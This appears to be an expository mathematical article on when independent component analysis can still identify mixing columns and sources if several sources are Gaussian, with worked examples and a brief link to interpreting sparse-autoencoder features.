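# Linear mixtures with several Gaussian sources: what can still be identified

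## Linear mixtures and why Gaussian sources are an exception

Independent component analysis (ICA) is a statistical method for recovering hidden signals from measurements that add those signals together in unknown proportions. Jeanny Hérault and Christian Jutten introduced it in signal processing in 1985, and researchers have since applied it to recordings of brain activity, financial time series and images. Its main assumption is that the hidden signals are statistically independent. If two or more of them have a Gaussian distribution (the normal, bell-shaped curve), ICA cannot separate those signals from each other, however much data is available. Textbooks often omit what happens to the remaining signals in that case.

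The usual illustration is a room with two people speaking at once and two microphones. Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent Component Analysis*, a tutorial on the method, write the two recordings as

X₁ = a₁₁S₁ + a₁₂S₂

X₂ = a₂₁S₁ + a₂₂S₂

where S₁ and S₂ are the two speech signals and the weights depend on how far each microphone stands from each speaker. (The model ignores echoes and delays.) Anyone who knew the four weights could solve the equations for S₁ and S₂ by school algebra. The listener knows neither the weights nor the speech, only that the two speakers talk independently, so that the value of one signal carries no information about the other. For any number of signals the model is X = AS. The hidden random variables in S are the sources, and A is the mixing matrix. In the basic version A is square and invertible, there is no noise, and all variables have mean zero.

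Each source has two vectors that are easy to confuse, a mixing column and a read-out direction. Hyvärinen and Oja use the example X₁ = 2S₁ + 3S₂, X₂ = 2S₁ + S₂. The mixing column of S₁ is (2, 2), the vector by which the data move when S₁ rises by one unit. The read-out direction of S₁ is the vector w for which w·X equals S₁. Here w is (−1/4, 3/4), the first row of the inverse of the mixing matrix A. Projecting the data onto the mixing column instead gives 2X₁ + 2X₂ = 8S₁ + 8S₂, an equal blend of both sources. A good read-out direction for S₁ has to cancel S₂, so it must be perpendicular to the mixing column of S₂, which is (3, 1), and it generally points in quite a different direction from the mixing column of S₁.

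Identifiability concerns whether the data contain enough information to find A. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, call a model identifiable if two different parameter values never produce the same distribution of observations. This property of the model does not depend on the estimation method or the sample size. In their example of a non-identifiable model, a computer simulates a coin toss by drawing a number from a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ and showing heads if the number is positive. Infinitely many tosses would determine the probability of heads, but that probability depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so the tosses cannot distinguish μ = 1, σ = 1 from μ = 2, σ = 2. Some function of the parameters can still be identifiable when the model is not, as the ratio is here.

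ICA fails the strict definition in three small ways even when everything goes well. The order of the sources is arbitrary, since S₁ and S₂ can trade names if their columns trade places. The scale is arbitrary too, because doubling a source and halving its column leaves the data as they were, and for the same reason so is the sign. Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, puts all three into one line:

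AS = (APΛ)(Λ⁻¹P⁻¹S)

for any permutation matrix P and any invertible diagonal matrix Λ. The right-hand side is again a mixture of independent sources. By convention researchers give every source unit variance, which settles the scale and leaves order and sign. They regard these leftovers as harmless, and they still speak of A as identifiable when nothing else is ambiguous.

Uniqueness of this kind also matters to researchers who interpret neural networks. At one layer and for one input position (in a language model, roughly one word or piece of a word), a network computes a vector of numbers called its activation. Interpretability researchers look for directions in the space of activations that correspond to recognisable properties of the input. They often use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few active entries of a dictionary of directions,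 called features. The dictionary entries resemble mixing columns, while the weights the SAE uses to compute each entry's strength from the activation are closer to read-out directions. Hyvärinen and colleagues note that ICA is very similar to dictionary learning in general, except mainly that a dictionary has more entries than the data have coordinates and its model includes noise. An SAE also aims at sparsity and makes no direct use of independence, so theorems about ICA do not automatically apply to it. Even so, if a quite different set of directions would account for the activations equally well, a researcher who attaches a meaning to one of them may be describing an accident of the training run. For unidentifiable models in general, Hyvärinen and colleagues think it "seems futile" to interpret the estimated quantities.

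### Whitening leaves a rotation

The covariance matrix Σ of the data, which we can estimate from samples, determines part of the unknown matrix A. If the sources are independent with unit variance, then Σ = AAᵀ. Whitening multiplies the data by Σ^(−1/2), the inverse of the symmetric square root of Σ, so that the new coordinates are uncorrelated and have unit variance. The mixing matrix of the whitened data, A′ = Σ^(−1/2)A, satisfies A′A′ᵀ = I. It is therefore orthogonal (its columns are perpendicular unit vectors), which makes it a rotation up to sign flips.

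In the example above, Σ has the rows (13, 7) and (7, 5). The mixing columns (2, 2) and (3, 1) are about 27 degrees apart. Whitening turns them into (1, 5)/√26 and (5, −1)/√26, which are perpendicular. By Forré's count, an unknown invertible matrix for k sources has k² free parameters and an orthogonal one has k(k−1)/2, so with two sources whitening reduces the problem from four unknowns to one angle. Because the inverse of an orthogonal matrix is its transpose, a source's mixing column and its read-out direction are the same vector in whitened coordinates.

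Covariances cannot determine the remaining rotation angle, because white data remain white under every rotation. *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?* (Comon, 1994) described ICA as an extension of principal component analysis because PCA can impose independence only up to second order. Zero correlation is a much weaker condition than independence. Hyvärinen and Oja give the example of a pair of variables that takes the values (0, 1), (0, −1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0) with probability 1/4 each. The correlation is zero, yet whenever one variable is non-zero the other must be zero. Finding the angle requires statistics that detect this kind of dependence.

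### Characteristic functions, cumulants and kurtosis

The most complete such statistic is the characteristic function, φ_X(t) = E[exp(i t·X)], where t is a vector with as many coordinates as X. No two distributions share a characteristic function. For a sum of independent variables it is the product of the individual characteristic functions, and a linear mixture is just such a sum, so

φ_X(t) = φ₁(a₁·t) φ₂(a₂·t) ⋯ φ_k(a_k·t)

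with a_j the mixing column of source j and φ_j the characteristic function of that source. Identifiability comes down to whether some other set of columns and sources can give the same product. Forré develops the entire theory from this factorisation.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and this is where cumulants come from. For a single variable Y, one expands log φ_Y(t) in powers of it; the coefficient of (it)^m/m! is the m-th cumulant κ_m (it exists if Y has a finite m-th absolute moment). The first cumulant is the mean and the second is the variance. The fourth is

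κ₄(Y) = E[(Y − EY)⁴] − 3 Var(Y)².

ICA relies mainly on two properties of cumulants. Cumulants of independent variables add, so κ_m(Y + Z) = κ_m(Y) + κ_m(Z), and multiplying a variable by c multiplies its mth cumulant by c^m, so κ_m(cY) = c^m κ_m(Y). The log characteristic function of a Gaussian, log φ(t) = iμt − σ²t²/2, has no terms above t², so every cumulant from the third onwards is zero. Among distributions with finite moments of every order, only Gaussians have this property.

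Dividing κ₄ by the squared variance gives the excess kurtosis, which equals the standardised fourth moment minus 3. The excess kurtosis is 0 for a Gaussian and −6/5 for a uniform distribution. It is +3 for the Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian, and −2, the lowest possible value, for a variable that is +1 or −1 with equal probability.

Zero excess kurtosis does not prove that a variable is Gaussian. Forré's counterexample, scaled to unit variance, equals −√3 or √3 with probability 1/6 each and 0 with probability 2/3. Its fourth moment is exactly 3, so its excess kurtosis is zero. Its sixth moment is 9, compared with 15 for a Gaussian, so a higher-order statistic does distinguish the two. Hyvärinen and Oja consider such distributions very rare. That may be true in practice, but the identifiability theorems require only that sources be non-Gaussian,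 whereas a method based on fourth moments also needs non-zero excess kurtosis, a condition that variables like this one fail.

### Rotating two Gaussians and two uniforms

Suppose the data are already white and only the angle is missing. Take two independent sources with unit variance and turn them by an angle θ:

Y₁ = S₁ cos θ + S₂ sin θ

Y₂ = −S₁ sin θ + S₂ cos θ

For any sources and any θ, Y₁ and Y₂ are uncorrelated and have unit variance. If they are also independent, they are as plausible as S₁ and S₂ as candidates for the true sources.

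For two Gaussian sources the joint density is

p(s₁, s₂) = (1/2π) exp(−(s₁² + s₂²)/2),

which depends on s₁ and s₂ only through the distance from the origin. Its contour lines are circles, and a circle looks the same after any rotation. The characteristic function leads to the same conclusion:

log φ_Y(u, v) = −½[(u cos θ − v sin θ)² + (u sin θ + v cos θ)²] = −½(u² + v²).

The cross terms cancel and θ drops out. Y₁ and Y₂ are therefore again two independent Gaussians with unit variance for every angle, so the angle cannot be identified from the observed distribution. Hyvärinen and colleagues give a rough count that makes this less surprising. Means and covariances determine a Gaussian distribution completely, and n variables have only about n²/2 covariances, too few to solve for the n² entries of a mixing matrix.

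Two uniform sources behave differently. With unit variance each ranges from −√3 to √3, and their joint density is constant on a square. Rotation tilts the square. At 45 degrees it stands on one corner, and when Y₁ reaches its maximum of √6, Y₂ can only be zero, so the two are no longer independent. The additivity of cumulants gives the excess kurtosis of Y₁ at any angle:

κ₄(Y₁) = −(6/5)(cos⁴ θ + sin⁴ θ) = −6/5 + (3/5) sin² 2θ.

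The excess kurtosis starts at −6/5, shrinks to −3/5 at 45 degrees, and returns to −6/5 at 90 degrees, where the rotation has exchanged the two sources and flipped a sign. A search for the angle with the largest absolute kurtosis will therefore find the true sources, up to order and sign. Forré proves more generally that if the sources are independent with unit variance and w is a vector of length one, the absolute excess kurtosis of w·S never exceeds the largest absolute excess kurtosis among the sources. If that maximum is above zero, w·S attains it only when it equals, up to sign, one of the sources that has it.

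The table gives the excess kurtosis of Y₁ for both pairs and for a mixed pair in which S₁ is uniform and S₂ is Gaussian.

| Angle θ | Two Gaussians | Two uniforms | Uniform S₁, Gaussian S₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | −1.20 | −1.20 |
| 22.5° | 0 | −0.90 | −0.87 |
| 45° | 0 | −0.60 | −0.30 |
| 90° | 0 | −1.20 | 0 |

In the mixed pair, only the uniform source contributes to the kurtosis, which is −(6/5) cos⁴ θ. Its absolute value peaks at 0 and 180 degrees, which gives the direction of the uniform source. The Gaussian source must then lie along the one perpendicular direction, so its direction is fixed too.

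### At most one Gaussian source

The general condition goes back to Comon, and Forré restates it as follows. Suppose the same data have two representations, each with an invertible mixing matrix and independent, non-constant sources, and at most one source in the first representation is Gaussian. Then the two mixing matrices agree except for the order and scale of their columns, and the sources agree up to the corresponding reordering and rescaling. If all sources have unit variance, only the order and signs remain undetermined.

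The condition comes from the Darmois–Skitovich theorem of the 1950s. *On the Darmois-Skitovich Theorem and Spatial Independence in Blind Source Separation* (Pavan and Miranda, 2018) attributes much of the theoretical understanding of ICA to this theorem. It states that if two linear combinations of independent variables are independent, every variable with non-zero weight in both is Gaussian. For whitened data, let S be the true sources and Y = CS an alternative set of independent unit-variance sources, where C is an orthogonal matrix. A true source that enters two of the alternative sources must be Gaussian, so each non-Gaussian source enters exactly one, and its column in C has a single non-zero entry, +1 or −1. When at most one source is Gaussian, at least all columns but one have this form, and the last column must have it too because it is perpendicular to the others. C then only reorders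 the sources and flips signs. With two Gaussian sources, the last step fails because the two remaining columns can rotate together in their common plane.

The condition concerns the recovery of every source, and some sources may still be identifiable when it fails. Hyvärinen and Oja write that ICA needs non-Gaussian components "to be possible", but they support this with a case in which all the sources are Gaussian. If we add a second Gaussian to the mixed pair above, we have one uniform source and two Gaussians. In whitened coordinates aligned with the sources, a unit-length read-out direction w = (w₁, w₂, w₃) yields a variable with excess kurtosis −(6/5)w₁⁴. The absolute value still peaks only at w = (±1, 0, 0), which is the uniform source. The full model is no longer identifiable, because the two Gaussians can rotate into each other, but the uniform source is as identifiable as before.

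Boscolo, Pan and Roychowdhury (2002) proved in *Beyond Comon's Identifiability Theorem for Independent Component Analysis* that this holds generally. They used a standard ICA criterion, minimising mutual information, which measures the statistical dependence among the recovered signals. When a mixture contains several Gaussian sources, this criterion can still separate every non-Gaussian source up to scale and order, and only the Gaussian sources stay mixed with each other. A related theorem treats the columns of the mixing matrix individually, rather than the extraction of sources, and applies even when there are more sources than observed coordinates.

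## Which mixing columns are still determined

Kagan, Linnik and Rao published the theorem in 1973, in the monograph *Characterization Problems in Mathematical Statistics*, twelve years before Hérault and Jutten introduced ICA. It compares two explanations of the same data,

X = AS + μ and X = BR + ν,

where S and R are vectors of independent sources and μ and ν are constant vectors. A and B need not be square, and one may have more columns than the other.

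We first simplify both explanations. We delete any column of zeros and absorb any constant source into the constant vector. We also merge sources whose columns are proportional, because the data depend only on a weighted sum of them. For example, if a₂ = 3a₁, then a₁S₁ + a₂S₂ = a₁(S₁ + 3S₂), and we cannot tell from X how the variable in brackets was formed. After these steps, no column is zero and no two columns of the same matrix are proportional.

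The theorem gives two possibilities for each column of B. Forré's restatement, given below, restores a proportionality constant missing from the book.

- If a column of B is not proportional to any column of A, its source is Gaussian.
- If a column of B equals λ times a column of A, the characteristic functions of the two sources satisfy φ_R(λt) = φ_S(t) exp(g(t)) near t = 0, where g is a polynomial. One of these two sources is Gaussian exactly when the other is.

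The same holds with A and B exchanged. Every column that belongs to a non-Gaussian source must therefore appear in both explanations. For example, rotating two white sources by 45 degrees replaces both columns with new ones that match neither original, so all the sources involved must be Gaussian.

### How the proof isolates one source

The 45-degree case is small enough to work through. Suppose the data X = (S₁, S₂) also equal R₁(1, 1) + R₂(1, −1), with R₁ and R₂ independent. Write ψ₁ and ψ₂ for the logarithms of the characteristic functions of S₁ and S₂, and χ₁ and χ₂ for those of R₁ and R₂. Taking logarithms of the factorised characteristic function of X, the two explanations give

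ψ₁(t₁) + ψ₂(t₂) = χ₁(t₁ + t₂) + χ₂(t₁ − t₂)

for all small t₁ and t₂. (Further from the origin a characteristic function may be zero and have no logarithm.)

Each term stays constant when t moves in one particular direction. Shifting t₂ alone leaves ψ₁(t₁) unchanged, so shifting t₂ by a small amount and subtracting the original equation removes ψ₁. Doing the same with t₁ removes ψ₂, and doing it with equal shifts of t₁ and t₂ removes χ₂. All three shifts change t₁ + t₂, so none of them removes χ₁. The third differences of χ₁ must therefore vanish for all small step sizes. Maurice Fréchet proved that a continuous function with this property is a polynomial of degree at most two. The logarithm of R₁'s characteristic function is then quadratic, so R₁ is Gaussian.

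The general proof works the same way. For every unwanted column d, we choose a shift h that is perpendicular to d but not to the column under study. Such an h exists because the two columns are not proportional. If A has k₁ columns and B has k₂, isolating an unmatched column of B takes k₁ + k₂ − 1 subtractions (when there are at least two columns to remove), so the remaining function is a polynomial of degree at most k₁ + k₂ − 2. For a matched pair of columns, the subtractions leave the difference between the two sources' log characteristic functions, which is the polynomial g.

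With many sources the bound on the degree is far above two, but Józef Marcinkiewicz's theorem of 1939 lowers it to two. If the characteristic function of a random variable has the form exp(g(t)) near the origin, with g a polynomial, then g has degree at most two and the variable is Gaussian. The proof extends the function to complex arguments x + iy. On each horizontal line, the absolute value of a characteristic function is largest at the imaginary axis, where x = 0. The real part of a polynomial of degree n grows fastest along n equally spaced rays from the origin. A ray off the imaginary axis would contradict that maximum, so all n rays must lie on the axis. The axis contains only two rays from the origin, one up and one down, so n cannot exceed two.

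Harald Cramér's 1936 theorem states that if the sum of two independent variables is Gaussian, both variables are Gaussian. So if merging proportional columns gives a combined source S₁ + 3S₂ that is Gaussian, then S₁ and S₂ are Gaussian too. Forré uses Cramér's theorem in this way to obtain the Darmois–Skitovich theorem as the case of two observed coordinates.

The proof of the dichotomy uses independence only once, to factorise the characteristic function. It does not require any moments to exist, so the result also covers sources such as Cauchy variables, whose variance is undefined, making whitening by the covariance matrix impossible.

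### Any number of Gaussian sources

For mixtures with several Gaussian sources it helps to collect everything Gaussian in one term:

X = AS + E.

Here S contains only the non-Gaussian sources, and E is a Gaussian vector, independent of S, with any covariance matrix Σ. E may include the contributions of many Gaussian sources, measurement noise correlated across coordinates, or both. Suppose AS + E can also be written as BR + F, where R and F meet the same conditions. Forré proves that A and B then have the same number of columns and the columns agree up to order and scale.

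To apply the dichotomy, the proof splits the Gaussian vector E back into separate sources by writing it as its mean plus CV, where CCᵀ = Σ and V is a vector of independent standard Gaussians. If Σ has rank two or more, we can rotate V until no column of C is proportional to a column of A. If Σ has rank one, C has only one column, which may be proportional to a column of A. In that case, its Gaussian merges with the corresponding source, which remains non-Gaussian because adding an independent Gaussian to a non-Gaussian variable never produces a Gaussian. Each column of B has a non-Gaussian source, so by the dichotomy it matches a column in the other explanation whose source is also non-Gaussian. The match is therefore a column of A, not C. Repeating the argument from A to B shows that the matching is one-to-one.

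Eriksson and Koivunen brought results of this type into ICA in a 2004 letter. Wang and Seigal cite it in *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* (2024) for the case without Gaussian sources, where the mixing matrix is identifiable if and only if no two of its columns are proportional. Eriksson's doctoral thesis, *Contributions to Theory and Algorithms of Independent Component Analysis and Signal Separation* (2004), includes the letter and notes that the work removed an earlier requirement of finite second moments. The letter also distinguishes identifiability, which concerns the mixing matrix, from separability, which concerns the recovery of the signals, and uniqueness, which concerns the distributions of the sources. Eriksson and Koivunen later extended the theory to complex-valued signals in *Complex Random Vectors and ICA Models*.

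The distinction between these properties matters most in the overcomplete case, where there are more sources than observed coordinates. The theorem on columns has no rank condition, so it still applies. For example, with two observed coordinates, three non-Gaussian sources with mixing columns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and any Gaussian noise, the distribution of X determines all three columns up to scale. But no read-out direction recovers the value of S₁ from an observation, because that direction would have to be perpendicular to both (0, 1) and (1, 1), and only the zero vector is.

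In the same example, the fourth cumulant of a projection w·X is the sum of κ₄(S_j)(a_j·w)⁴ over the three sources, and the Gaussian noise contributes nothing. As a function of w, this is a polynomial with five coefficients. Each of the three columns has an unknown direction and an unknown strength, which makes six unknowns, so fourth-order cumulants alone cannot determine the columns even though the full distribution does. An algorithm that relies on fourth-order statistics may therefore fail on a mixture whose columns are identifiable. The corresponding polynomial for the sixth cumulant has seven coefficients.

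### What remains open about a source's distribution

The theorem determines the columns more sharply than it determines the sources. Assume for now that A has full column rank, so that no column is a linear combination of the others. This limits the number of non-Gaussian sources to the number of observed coordinates. A then has a left inverse, and multiplying the data by it yields each non-Gaussian source plus some Gaussian noise. If S_j and R_j are corresponding sources in two explanations of the data, this gives

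S_j + N = λR_j + N′,

where N and N′ are Gaussian and independent of the source on their side of the equation. Apart from a shift and a change of scale, the two distributions can therefore differ only by a Gaussian factor, an independent Gaussian variable that one can split off a source as a summand.

The ambiguity appears even with a single observed coordinate. Let X = ε + N, where ε is +1 or −1 with equal probability and N is a standard Gaussian. We can treat ε as the source and N as noise, treat ε + N as the source with no noise, or split the variance of N equally between the source and the noise. In more dimensions, a Gaussian factor G_j of the source S_j, with variance σ², contributes a_jG_j to the data. This is a Gaussian vector with covariance σ²a_ja_jᵀ, so it can equally be counted as part of E.

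Because of this ambiguity, the usual convention of giving each source unit variance no longer fixes the length of a non-Gaussian column when noise is present. In the example, ε has variance 1 and ε + N has variance 2, so rescaling ε + N to unit variance stretches its mixing column by √2. The data still determine the line along which the column lies.

Forré removes the ambiguity with a stronger assumption. A variable is Gaussian-free if it has no Gaussian factor with positive variance. To check whether a variable Z has a Gaussian factor with standard deviation s, we divide its characteristic function φ_Z(t) by that of the Gaussian, which gives φ_Z(t) exp(s²t²/2). If the quotient is itself a characteristic function, the factor exists. Since no characteristic function exceeds 1 in absolute value, this requires

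|φ_Z(t)| ≤ exp(−s²t²/2) for all t.

Every variable with a Gaussian factor thus has a characteristic function that decays at least as fast as a Gaussian's. The inequality also implies that the possible values of s are bounded above. Otherwise φ_Z would equal 1 at t = 0 and zero everywhere else, which is impossible because characteristic functions are continuous.

A second simple test uses the variable's range. Any variable confined to an interval or a half-line is Gaussian-free, because a Gaussian factor would spread probability over the whole real line. The table applies both tests to some common distributions.

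| Distribution | Gaussian-free? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Yes | Bounded |
| Random sign (±1) | Yes | Bounded |
| Exponential | Yes | No negative values |
| Laplace with scale b | Yes | Characteristic function 1/(1 + b²t²) decays more slowly than any Gaussian's |
| Student t | Yes | Characteristic function decays only exponentially |
| Random sign plus standard Gaussian | No | The largest Gaussian factor has standard deviation 1 |
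| Gaussian | No | Nothing but a constant remains after splitting |

The random sign plus Gaussian noise is non-Gaussian, so the theorem on columns covers it, but it is not Gaussian-free. Its characteristic function is cos(t) exp(−t²/2). Dividing this by the characteristic function of a Gaussian with standard deviation s gives cos(t) exp((s² − 1)t²/2). At s = 1 the quotient is cos(t), the characteristic function of the random sign. If s is greater than 1, the quotient grows without bound.

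Forré also proves that every real-valued random variable has the same distribution as Y + G, where Y is Gaussian-free and G is an independent Gaussian, possibly of variance zero. This splitting is unique except that a constant can move between Y and G. If A has full column rank and both explanations of the data use Gaussian-free sources, the source distributions agree up to order, scale and shift, and the Gaussian noise terms E and F have equal covariance matrices. The noise may have any covariance, so its coordinates can be correlated.

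Assuming that the sources are Gaussian-free excludes no data that the model could otherwise describe, because we can move any Gaussian factor of a source into E and keep the Gaussian-free remainder. In effect, the assumption assigns all Gaussian variation to E. However, being Gaussian-free is a property of the exact distribution, so we can seldom tell from data whether a source has it. For example, adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.01 to a Laplace variable removes the property but hardly changes the density.

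Without full column rank, even a noiseless mixture can leave the source distributions open. Take four sources with columns (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1). The identity

2t₁² + 2t₂² = (t₁ + t₂)² + (t₁ − t₂)²

means that Gaussians of variance 2 on the columns (1, 0) and (0, 1) contribute exactly the same to the data as Gaussians of variance 1 on the columns (1, 1) and (1, −1). Starting from four non-Gaussian variables, we may therefore add Gaussian factors to the sources on (1, 0) and (0, 1), or instead to those on (1, 1) and (1, −1), and obtain the same distribution of X. The four columns are the same in both versions, while every source has a different distribution. With still more columns the differences need not even be Gaussian, because the dichotomy does not by itself limit the polynomial g to degree two.

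### One Gaussian source in an overcomplete mixture

When exactly one source is Gaussian, its column may also be identifiable. By Comon's theorem, it always is if the mixture is square and invertible. Wang and Seigal found the condition for overcomplete mixtures.

Wang and Seigal call a mixing matrix identifiable if the distribution of the data determines all its columns, up to order and scale, whatever the distributions of the sources, provided at most one source is Gaussian. The columns only have to be unique among mixtures with no more sources and the same number of Gaussian ones. Wang and Seigal prove that a matrix with columns a_j, no two of them proportional, is identifiable if and only if the linear span of the rank-one matrices a_ja_jᵀ contains no matrix bbᵀ where b is a real vector not proportional to any column.

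The condition involves only products of two entries, as a covariance matrix does, although ICA usually depends on higher-order statistics. The reason is that a Gaussian has no cumulants above the second. The dichotomy already determines the non-Gaussian columns, so two competing explanations can differ only in the column of the Gaussian source, a in one and b in the other. The covariance of the data has to come out the same in both. The non-Gaussian sources can absorb a discrepancy by gaining or losing Gaussian factors, each of which changes the covariance by a multiple of a_ja_jᵀ. With unit variance for the Gaussian source, the two columns are therefore interchangeable only if

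bbᵀ = aaᵀ + Σ_j λ_j a_ja_jᵀ

for some numbers λ_j, where the sum runs over the non-Gaussian columns. Conversely, any solution of this equation with a new vector b yields a counterexample, because one can choose sources with the required Gaussian factors.

Wang and Seigal give an explicit counterexample with two observed coordinates. Let s₁ and s₂ be exponential variables and r₁ and r₂ standard Gaussians, all independent, and let

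X₁ = s₁ + r₁ + r₂

X₂ = s₂ + 2r₂.

In one description the Gaussian source is r₂, with column (1, 2), and the non-Gaussian sources are s₁ + r₁ and s₂. In the other the Gaussian source is r₁ + r₂, with column (1, 1), and the non-Gaussian sources are s₁ and s₂ − r₁ + r₂. The sources in the second description are independent because r₁ + r₂ and r₂ − r₁ are uncorrelated Gaussians. The non-Gaussian columns are (1, 0) and (0, 1) in both descriptions, as the theorem on columns requires, but the data do not determine whether the Gaussian column is (1, 2) or (1, 1).

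In each description, one of the non-Gaussian sources contains a Gaussian factor. If we require these sources to be Gaussian-free, s₁ and s₂ remain and the Gaussian vector is (r₁ + r₂, 2r₂). Its covariance matrix, with rows (2, 2) and (2, 4), has rank two, so no single Gaussian source could produce the vector. The Gaussian part of the counterexample is therefore two-dimensional, and it looks one-dimensional only because a non-Gaussian source contains some of it. By Forré's theorem, the covariance of E is determined if the non-Gaussian columns have full column rank and their sources are Gaussian-free in both explanations. When E comes from one Gaussian source, this covariance has rank one and gives that source's column up to scale.

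For matrices with no special structure, Wang and Seigal's condition depends almost entirely on the numbers of sources and observed coordinates. With p coordinates, a randomly chosen matrix is identifiable with probability one if there are at most p(p − 1)/2 sources in total. Four coordinates thus allow six sources, and ten allow 45. Matrices with more than p(p − 1)/2 + 1 columns are not identifiable. At exactly p(p − 1)/2 + 1 columns, the result depends on p. With four coordinates and seven sources, a random matrix is not identifiable, while with ten coordinates and 46 sources, some random matrices are identifiable and others are not. Two coordinates allow two sources and three allow four, one more in each case than the general bound of p(p − 1)/2. If no source is Gaussian, a matrix with any number of columns is identifiable as long as no two columns are proportional.

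Checking a particular matrix is harder than counting its columns. In the published version of their paper, Wang and Seigal (2026) note that the check amounts to solving a system of quadratic equations, and that no polynomial-time algorithm for it is known. They also turn their proof into an estimation method, which recovers the non-Gaussian columns by decomposing the fourth-order cumulants into fourth powers, then searches for one more rank-one matrix in the span of the matrices a_ja_jᵀ and the data's covariance. Like other fourth-order methods, it requires the non-Gaussian sources to have non-zero fourth cumulants.

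If two sources are Gaussian, no mixing matrix is fully identifiable. As in the square case, we can rotate the two sources into each other and adjust their columns to match. No condition on the other columns can prevent this, however many coordinates we observe.

### Which read-outs are exactly Gaussian

Cramér's theorem also determines which projections of the data have an exactly Gaussian distribution. For a read-out direction w, the model gives

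w·X = (w·a₁)S₁ + ⋯ + (w·a_k)S_k + w·E,

where S₁ to S_k are the non-Gaussian sources. If w is perpendicular to all their columns, only w·E is left, which is Gaussian. (It may have variance zero; a constant counts as a Gaussian here.) Now suppose that w is not perpendicular to the column of some non-Gaussian source S_j. Then w·X is the sum of (w·a_j)S_j and other terms independent of it. If this sum were Gaussian, Cramér's theorem would make (w·a_j)S_j Gaussian, and since w·a_j is not zero, S_j would be Gaussian too, which contradicts the assumption. So w·X is exactly Gaussian if and only if w is perpendicular to every non-Gaussian column.

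A nonzero linear combination of the non-Gaussian sources therefore cannot be Gaussian. This requires the sources to be independent, since dependent non-Gaussian signals can have a linear combination that is exactly Gaussian.

The directions with exactly Gaussian read-outs form a linear subspace. With p observed coordinates, its dimension is p minus the rank of the matrix of non-Gaussian columns. For example, with one uniform and two Gaussian sources in three dimensions, these directions form a plane. In the overcomplete example with columns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the rank is two, the same as the number of coordinates, so every non-zero read-out is non-Gaussian, no matter how many Gaussian sources we add. The full set of exactly Gaussian read-outs also determines the span of the non-Gaussian columns, which consists of all vectors perpendicular to those read-outs. Finding this span does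 not require separating the individual sources.

The distinction between a mixing column and a read-out direction matters here too. In the earlier mixture X₁ = 2S₁ + 3S₂, X₂ = 2S₁ + S₂, with S₁ uniform and S₂ Gaussian, the mixing column of S₁ is (2, 2). Projecting onto the perpendicular vector (1, −1) removes S₁ and gives X₁ − X₂ = 2S₂, which is Gaussian. Projecting onto (3, 1), the mixing column of the Gaussian source, gives 3X₁ + X₂ = 8S₁ + 10S₂, which is not Gaussian because it still contains S₁.

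Projecting the data onto the mixing column a_j of a non-Gaussian source never gives an exactly Gaussian variable, because the source's coefficient in that projection is a_j·a_j, the squared length of the column, which cannot be zero. A direction whose projection is exactly Gaussian therefore cannot be the mixing column of a non-Gaussian source, whether or not the data are white. The same would hold for directions in a neural network's activations, to the extent that a linear mixture of independent sources describes those activations.

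A projection can have zero excess kurtosis without being Gaussian, because the non-zero fourth cumulants of its sources can cancel. Let S₁ be uniform and S₂ Laplace, independent and both with unit variance. The fourth cumulant of w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ is −1.2w₁⁴ + 3w₂⁴, which is zero when w₁ is about 1.26 times w₂. Cramér's theorem implies that this projection is not Gaussian, and its sixth cumulant is positive. A projection can also be close to Gaussian without any cancellation. For example, the sum of 100 independent Laplace variables with equal variances has an excess kurtosis of only 0.03.

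## The rotation left among Gaussian sources, and what can fix it

Suppose a mixture contains q Gaussian sources. We collect them in a vector G of independent Gaussians with mean zero and unit variance, and write B for the matrix of their mixing columns. The theorem on columns determines the columns of the non-Gaussian sources, but not B. The Gaussian sources contribute BG to the data, a Gaussian vector with characteristic function

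exp(−½ tᵀBBᵀt).

B enters this expression only through the covariance matrix BBᵀ. For any orthogonal q × q matrix Q,

(BQ)(BQ)ᵀ = BQQᵀBᵀ = BBᵀ,

so the columns BQ produce exactly the same distribution as the columns B. The sources change to match, because BG = (BQ)(QᵀG) and QᵀG is again a vector of independent Gaussians with unit variance. Conversely, if two matrices B and C with q columns each satisfy BBᵀ = CCᵀ, then C = BQ for some orthogonal Q. For a given covariance and number of Gaussian sources, the rotation (with possible sign flips) is therefore the whole ambiguity.

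A rotation in q dimensions has q(q−1)/2 free angles: one for two Gaussian sources, 45 for ten and 4,950 for a hundred. With 100 Gaussian sources and 100 observed coordinates, B has 10,000 entries, but the covariance matrix has only 5,050 distinct entries. More samples improve the estimates of those 5,050 numbers but don't help determine the 4,950 angles.

### An example in three dimensions

Let L be a Laplace source with unit variance and mixing column (1, 1, 1), and let G₁ and G₂ be Gaussian sources with columns (3, 0, 0) and (0, 4, 0). The data are

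X₁ = L + 3G₁

X₂ = L + 4G₂

X₃ = L.

Rotating the Gaussian sources by 45 degrees replaces them with (G₁ + G₂)/√2 and (G₂ − G₁)/√2. The table compares the two descriptions.

| Property of the Gaussian part | Original | After a 45° rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Columns | (3, 0, 0) and (0, 4, 0) | (2.12, 2.83, 0) and (−2.12, 2.83, 0) |
| Lengths of the columns | 3 and 4 | 3.54 and 3.54 |
| Angle between the columns | 90° | 73.7° |
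| Non-zero entries | 2 | 4 |
| Span | The plane X₃ = 0 | The plane X₃ = 0 |
| Variances in the three coordinates | 9, 16, 0 | 9, 16, 0 |
| Covariances between coordinates | 0 | 0 |

The rotated columns no longer lie along the coordinate axes and are no longer perpendicular. For a general angle θ, the first column becomes (3 cos θ, 4 sin θ, 0), which traces an ellipse as θ varies. Every direction in the plane is therefore the direction of a Gaussian mixing column in some valid description of the data.

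Perpendicular columns are not a reason to prefer a description, because every covariance matrix has a description with perpendicular columns, and principal component analysis finds it whether or not the true columns are perpendicular. If the true columns had been (2.12, 2.83, 0) and (−2.12, 2.83, 0), principal component analysis of the Gaussian part would still return (3, 0, 0) and (0, 4, 0).

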